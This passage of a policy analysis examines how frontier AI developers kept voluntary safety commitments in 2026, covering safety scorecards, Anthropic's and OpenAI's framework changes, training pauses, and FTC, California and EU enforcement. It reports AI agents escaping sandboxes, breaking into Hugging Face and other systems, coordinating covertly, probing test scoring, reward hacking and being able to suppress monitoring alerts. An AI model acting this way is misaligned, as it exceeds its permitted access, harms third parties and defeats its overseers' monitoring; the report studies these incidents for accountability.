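The panel can use news reports to consider conduct that a company would never publicise. But seven people's averaged opinions are harder to reproduce than the results of a checklist, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The grades also cover much more than compliance with commitments. For instance, the reviewers criticised the companies' military work, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments ruled out. DeepSeek signed neither set, so its F cannot measure how well it kept them. The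 grades alone therefore cannot establish the claim in the title of the institute's press release for the previous edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), though that claim is probably true of some of the companies.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates voluntary commitments as a system of government rather than company by company. It uses one question for each of six values from political theory and rates the system on each as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

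| Value | Question, in short | Rating of voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Must companies answer to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively contest decisions? | Failing |
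| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement keep working if part of it broke down? | Failing |

This was the worst record of the six arrangements he compared. American regulation of AI in medical devices got no "failing" ratings and only one "strained". Rost devised the framework and gave all the ratings himself, and he offers the results as hypotheses for other raters to test. His statement that self-reporting is the only accountability mechanism seems a little too strong, since government institutes had tested several developers' models. But they tested with the companies' permission and could not block a release, so "failing" may still be the right rating.

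His ratings concern how the system works and would mostly stay the same even if every company kept every promise. They show that a breach would have few formal consequences, but not that breaches are common.

### Evidence about conduct

Direct evidence is scarcer, and it sometimes seems to conflict with the scores. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three available points for red-teaming. But a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and the newspaper reported that the company had rushed through its internal tests in a week, as Transformer recounts. These accounts can both be true, because the points reward a company for having tested its models, while the whistleblower was complaining about how badly OpenAI had tested one of them.

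Independent tests can catch some of what developers' own disclosures leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that such tests do not always confirm what developers report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker launched by the safety company Gray Swan that runs 17 benchmarks on leading models. One measures how well models resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against an open-weight Nvidia model. Another benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model games a task to score well without completing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

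These tests have the great advantage of not relying on a company's description of itself. But neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a maximum rate for reward hacking, so even a rate of 62.8% does not break them. An outside test of a released model also cannot show who can copy its weights or whether the developer finished its own evaluations before launch.

### Where the scores agree

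The table shows results from three of the studies for some of the companies. The studies use different scales, so readers can compare companies within a column but not results across columns.

| Company | White House commitments, disclosures to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Written safety framework, 2025 (SaferAI) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
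| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. They probably take more precautions than most, though in all three studies a company also scores higher for writing things down. The order below them varies more between studies. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's has more discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute considers a wider range of evidence and puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

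The studies also agree that companies publish too little for outsiders to check them properly, and disclosure may be declining. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates what developers disclose about their main models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). New questions and newly added companies explain some of the fall. If companies really are disclosing less, their compliance scores could drop without any change in conduct, and a breach would be harder to spot.

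None of the scores can show that a promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies kept their promise to the White House to report their models' capabilities, but they would surely have advertised those anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing business practices. A better test is whether a company kept a promise that later conflicted with its interests, because a company that had promised only what already suited it would then have a reason to stop.

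## What companies did when a promise became costly

Several promises conflicted with developers' interests in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause, but withdrew that promise before it had to act on it. OpenAI slowed its next flagship model, as its safety framework required, and stopped a good deal of other work after its AI agents broke into outside systems. Anthropic and Meta also held things back, though no published rule appears to have required it.

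### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic activated the third level (ASL-3) in May 2025. It is meant to keep people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons and to keep most thieves from stealing the model's weights. In version 2.2 of the policy, from the same month, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised that, if quicker interim measures failed, it would withdraw a released model that it could not make safe and delete weights that it could not protect.

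Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, so the promise had been weaker since then than many people thought.

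Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Promises to delay remain in an appendix, but only for two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
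| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
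| A close race in which at least one rival is careless | No delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. One close rival is enough to cancel the first promise, and one careless rival is enough to cancel the second. The last row, which follows from the others, describes the situation in which people would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic decides for itself which situation applies and concedes that it often won't have enough information to be sure. It kept the appendix in version 3.4, from July.

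In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) says its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic doubted that evidence of danger would persuade others to act. It also thought that one company might be unable to build some future safeguards alone. The research institute RAND describes the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, and it deserves some credit for not doing that.

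The timing is harder to defend. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one, though it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of what an affirmative case would have. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also argued that thresholds with burdensome requirements give a company a reason not to declare that it has reached them. That is true, but it is at least as good a reason to let an outsider make the declaration.

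thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking it had not, because the old policy allowed the board to change it and Anthropic had not yet faced a pause. But people had relied on a stronger reading of the policy. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did.

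Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits and not presume that change is bad. Otherwise, he says, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes, and he himself would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. This advice is sensible for most company policies but works less well for a commitment, because outsiders can rely on a commitment only if the company does not revise it every time its view of the merits changes.

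Williams and Freund, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI but gave their own views, became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. It still promises unconditionally to maintain ASL-3 protections. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. Still, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a report will cause much less alarm than pausing would. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the reports. On balance, they prefer honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they say they already thought it unlikely to pause. That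 may be the most damaging judgement, because it means two well-informed readers had little trust in the pledge even while it was in force.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also

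- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The company summarised these conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the clause still drew criticism at once, as Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper than Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards and let it lower them when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI's minimum is only slightly more protection than the rival has, which is very little if the rival releases a dangerous model with almost none. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

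Under a less noticed passage, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough. That includes rivals' models and what is publicly known about their protections. This passage may matter more than the special clause because a rival's carelessness can influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

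### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. They broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

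OpenAI let outsiders investigate, though it could have refused. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

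OpenAI was slower to inform the Australian government. Its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks. A company needs some time to work out what happened, but even a short, uncertain warning would have allowed those responsible for the portal to start checking their records much sooner.

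Anthropic also disclosed incidents. On 30 July, it said that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic found the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of these intrusions had apparently gone unrecognised for about three months, until OpenAI's accident prompted a search.

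### What stopped, and for how long

The developers' responses differed considerably in scope. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| What stopped in 2026 | Trigger | What carried on | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some development of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Testing and work on safeguards | Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement |
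| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face intrusion and rapid internal progress | Other research and customer products | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | Smaller training runs and evaluations | 28 August |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Security tests and, apparently, customer products | 1 October, after 11 days |
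| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Work on later versions | No release known, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Intrusions by its own models | Model releases | RL after several weeks; evaluations unclear |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

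The slowdown of Astra is the best example of a developer keeping a written promise to its own disadvantage. OpenAI applied its rule about safeguards during development as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

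The delay was short, though. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August and released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI had also written in its framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level.

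On the same day, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in RL training and said its largest planned run remained on hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published *Path to Astra* in September. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them probably did little to delay the version customers got.

The safeguards from August did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped RL training of its frontier models and its staff's use of them. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. But OpenAI's dates suggest that the September escape was the trigger. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began,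 as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on the day of the escape.

During those 11 days OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is somewhat reassuring, but the escapes suggest that the company had restarted its largest run in August with serious holes in the containment. Searching harder for them before restarting would have taken perhaps another week or two.

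Less is known about the other cases. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the halts do not seem to have disrupted its commercial schedule much. In September, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Without a start date, a test result or a condition for release, outsiders cannot tell whether that delay was different from an ordinary product delay.

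### Self-restraint or a response to exposure

OpenAI insisted that its August measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Altman told *Time* that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company’s momentum", as quoted by Forkast. Saying this required no sacrifice, and neither did Dario Amodei's promise not to bend to pressure.

The order of events suggests that the companies acted mostly because of public exposure. Hugging Face disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed. Both companies also knew that the government might intervene, since the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market in June and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry.

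Two of OpenAI's decisions fit this explanation less well. It slowed Astra because of a test that only OpenAI had run, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and the public found out from a newspaper. Fear of government action could still explain both decisions. A developer that released a stronger hacking model with weak safeguards two months after the Fable episode would have risked an export-control letter of its own.

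Ordinary commercial prudence could also explain much of OpenAI's decision to pause. Few banks would buy an agent that acts outside its instructions, and a company has obvious reasons to keep hundreds of agents from moving freely through its own network. To that extent, the pauses protected OpenAI's business and were less of a sacrifice than they looked.

Costs are a partial guide to self-restraint. OpenAI said that the August changes had come at "great cost", and experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July intrusion had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. Its new monitoring is much more expensive. According to The Next Web, the monitoring is mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs and adds about 20% to the computing they need. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring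 while rivals do without it, that will be better evidence of self-restraint than any of the pauses.

Better evidence about motives could come from OpenAI's records. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outsider with access to the internal dates could check when OpenAI learned of each incident, what it stopped as a result, and whether the victim or the press knew by then. If OpenAI reacted as strongly to incidents that nobody else had noticed, exposure would be a poor explanation for its reactions. It would also help to know whether managers wrote down the conditions for restarting before the pause began, and whether they kept to them when a rival was about to release something.

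On the evidence so far, exposure probably explains when most of the pauses started, but it doesn't fully explain their extent. OpenAI stopped more in September, after a minor and quickly contained escape, than in August, after an attack on five services. That could be because it had learned from the first incident, or because far more people were watching by then.

Apart from the Astra slowdown, these pauses are also weak evidence of whether developers keep promises, because the companies had not clearly promised to pause. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in the summer, six months after giving up its duty to pause, and nobody outside the company could have made it start or continue the pause.

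### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the same theme.

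The division between the three steps follows the logic of Anthropic's February policy. A company can admit evaluators on its own without giving up much, but one that slowed down alone might fall behind its competitors. Anthropic therefore promised unconditionally to admit evaluators and left the pace of development to a future agreement. A promise to admit evaluators is also better than a promise to pause because anyone can check whether the evaluators have arrived.

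A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, gives some idea of what such evaluators could achieve. The Straits Times reports that the two organisations found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

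The review took place earlier in 2026, so it may not count as progress on the September pledge. There is little public evidence of how far either company has carried out the pledge, or of whether the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval. The evaluators would be well placed to see incidents that never reach the press and to check whether a company had repaired its defences before it resumed training. Neither company is known to have offered them the power to keep training paused until the repairs were made.

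## Who can enforce a voluntary commitment

Outside evaluators can detect a breach, but someone also has to judge it and penalize the company. Possible enforcers differ considerably in how much of this they can do.

| Possible enforcer | Detecting a breach | Judging it | Punishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Can demand documents, usually after an incident | Yes, subject to the courts | Yes |
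| Regulators under AI statutes | Mostly from companies' own reports; the EU can also test models | Yes | Yes, up to a cap |
| The White House, under the Accord | Depends on what the companies show it | Informally | Only with powers from elsewhere |
| Outside auditors | Yes, as far as the company lets them look | They can report a finding | No |
| Whistleblowers | Often better than anyone | No | No |
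| Insurers | Partly, before they agree to cover a company | Only to set a price | Can charge more or refuse cover |
| Investors | Rarely | Through a lawsuit | Can sell or sue |

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The FTC, the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

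The FTC has long used its power to police deception against companies that break voluntary promises. The legal commentary *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren’t just voluntary* notes that the agency has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, though most ended in settlements, and argues that AI commitments are enforceable in the same way. If a developer advertised that an outside auditor monitors its models when it had not hired one, that would probably be among the simplest deception cases the FTC could bring.

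If the FTC acted against a developer for breaking a voluntary commitment, it would be enforcing the statute against misleading customers. It would not need to be a party to the commitment, just as it is not a party to the privacy policies it enforces. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, suggest that a judge might wonder how the FTC could enforce a voluntary agreement to which it is not a party, but that would be a good objection only if the FTC were suing for breach of contract.

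Materiality is a more serious difficulty. A bank that buys a coding assistant probably did not choose it for the seller's precautions against biological weapons, so the seller could argue that breaking its promise to take them affected no purchase. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can try to rebut this. Promises that agents will stay within their instructions are easier to enforce this way, because customers care about them.

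Deception law works much better against a company that secretly breaks a promise than against one that openly withdraws it just before it becomes hard to keep. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, it published the new text and its reasons, so the change misled nobody who became a customer in March.

The penalties also tend to come late. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, which usually lasts 20 years, and can then seek roughly $53,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The agency has occasionally imposed the more drastic remedy of deletion. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, delete the algorithms it had built with their photographs. Losing a flagship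 model would hurt a frontier developer more than most fines, but the FTC would find deletion harder to justify if the company had deceived people about its safeguards rather than about how it got their data.

### The investigations of 2026

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC investigation of AI developers that began earlier in 2026 covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. On 14 October the agency sent the two developers civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Axios reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, in which the agency would compare what a company told customers with what it did. The FTC also plans to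 make executives testify. There is no public sign yet of a formal complaint against either developer.

The FTC seems willing to read its powers broadly. In July it proposed a policy statement on AI and accuracy, which the White House had ordered as part of a campaign against state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) finds that the proposal does little to free companies from those laws and instead sets out "a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models" as possible sources of deception.

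California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. His office accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, his office calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and asks the court to change the company's practices and take any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it had investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards.

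The case against OpenAI is the most important test so far of whether safety promises can have legal consequences. It is an imperfect test because much of the complaint concerns dangerous conduct that might be unlawful even if OpenAI had promised nothing. No court has ruled on the case yet.

The case also shows how hard detection is, even for an official with subpoena power. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the state sued knowing of few incidents beyond those that OpenAI or its victims had already made public.

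Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites its October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding, in a research report, that more capable models are harder to supervise. A prosecutor can hardly ignore such admissions. But a company's lawyers will notice that publishing them helped the other side, and may advise publishing less next time unless the law requires it.

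### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Under SB 53, California can enforce a developer's promise without showing that a customer cared about it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow their published frameworks and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. They can still rewrite a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

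New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act goes further because its duties do not depend on what a company chose to promise.

| Law | Main duty | In force from | Maximum fine | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Two public accusations against OpenAI; no known penalty |
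| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, as it has not started |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |

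Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its makers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but conceded that it had no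 definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Both sides agreed on most of the facts but found them hard to judge. OpenAI had written the rule, then explained what it meant in the report released with the model. It may have been honest about its original intention, but a company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day is only loosely bound by its own rules. It would be better to give the regulator's reading some weight, or to hold a company to the plain wording until it publishes a correction. Without a safeguard like these, SB 53 also rewards companies for writing vague frameworks.

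In September the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This second accusation should be easier to judge, since it is about whether OpenAI published the assessments.

SB 53 also has a large gap. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the law did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, considers that gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen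 it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The EU's arrangement comes closest to having all three parts of enforcement. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, and the European Commission can impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on how they apply it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.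 Meta must still comply with the Act, which is the main difference between this Code and the American pledges. However, the EU's powers to fine these developers are a few months old, and nobody knows how willing it will be to use them against companies the American government regards as national assets.

### What the penalties would deter

To deter a company from rushing a release, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal what the company would gain. If doing so would gain Anthropic half a month's revenue and the chance of detection were 20%, the fine would have to be about $9 billion.

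SB 53 allows a fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $122 million a day, so it earned $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $200,000, or under two and a half minutes of revenue. The state would have to prove some 9,000 violations for the fines to total $9 billion. Even if detection were certain, a single fine would deter almost nothing that a frontier developer might do for money.

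The European fine is much larger. At the same average rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $44 billion a year, and 3% of that is $1.3 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is about $270 million. That would deter a breach worth two days of revenue, but not one worth half a month. Even certain detection would not deter the larger breach, because 3% of a year's revenue is only 11 days' worth. The Commission also has to base the fine on the previous financial year's revenue, which helps a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The EU's most serious threat is probably to force a model off the European market for several months, because that could easily cost the company more than the fine.

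Older consumer laws may allow larger penalties than the new AI statutes because they set penalties per violation, and a chatbot with many customers could commit many violations. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's safety, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 900,000 violations would come to $9 billion. Judges rarely impose penalties close to such totals. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 misleading communications about surgical mesh. That was a large penalty for a consumer case, but less than three days of Anthropic's revenue.

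These comparisons assume that a company cares only about money and not about the trouble a lawsuit causes. An executive facing days of testimony, a court order and a nervous board may well be more careful than the comparisons suggest, though the fines alone are still far too small to deter a company.

### The Accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the four layers of control they agreed to. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set a date for each layer.

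| What each company agreed to | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that track a model's behaviour in cyber security, biology and chemistry and stop it from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
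| An external auditor to check the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to review the audit reports and see that managers act on them | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Few of the 2023 commitments were this easy to check. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others because a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it.

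It will be much harder to tell whether the controls are any good. The companies write their own minimum standards, choose their own auditors and send the results to their own boards, so a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and a committee that meets once a year. Nothing in the published commitments requires them to show an audit report to the public or the government.

The Accord contains no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. The administration can still punish a company that embarrasses it. It can cancel contracts, send another export-control letter or encourage the FTC to act, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. Axios reported that in October the task force called Anthropic's use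 of government systems "fraudulent" and responded by announcing that every developer must immediately report and repair such incidents. It is unclear what law would support a penalty for ignoring that instruction.

Such threats can influence a company, but they have little connection with the Accord's text. In June the administration took Anthropic's models off the market without showing that Anthropic had broken any promise. A company that can lose market access even when it keeps its commitments has less reason to keep them, and will probably put more effort into staying on good terms with officials.

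### The Paris call

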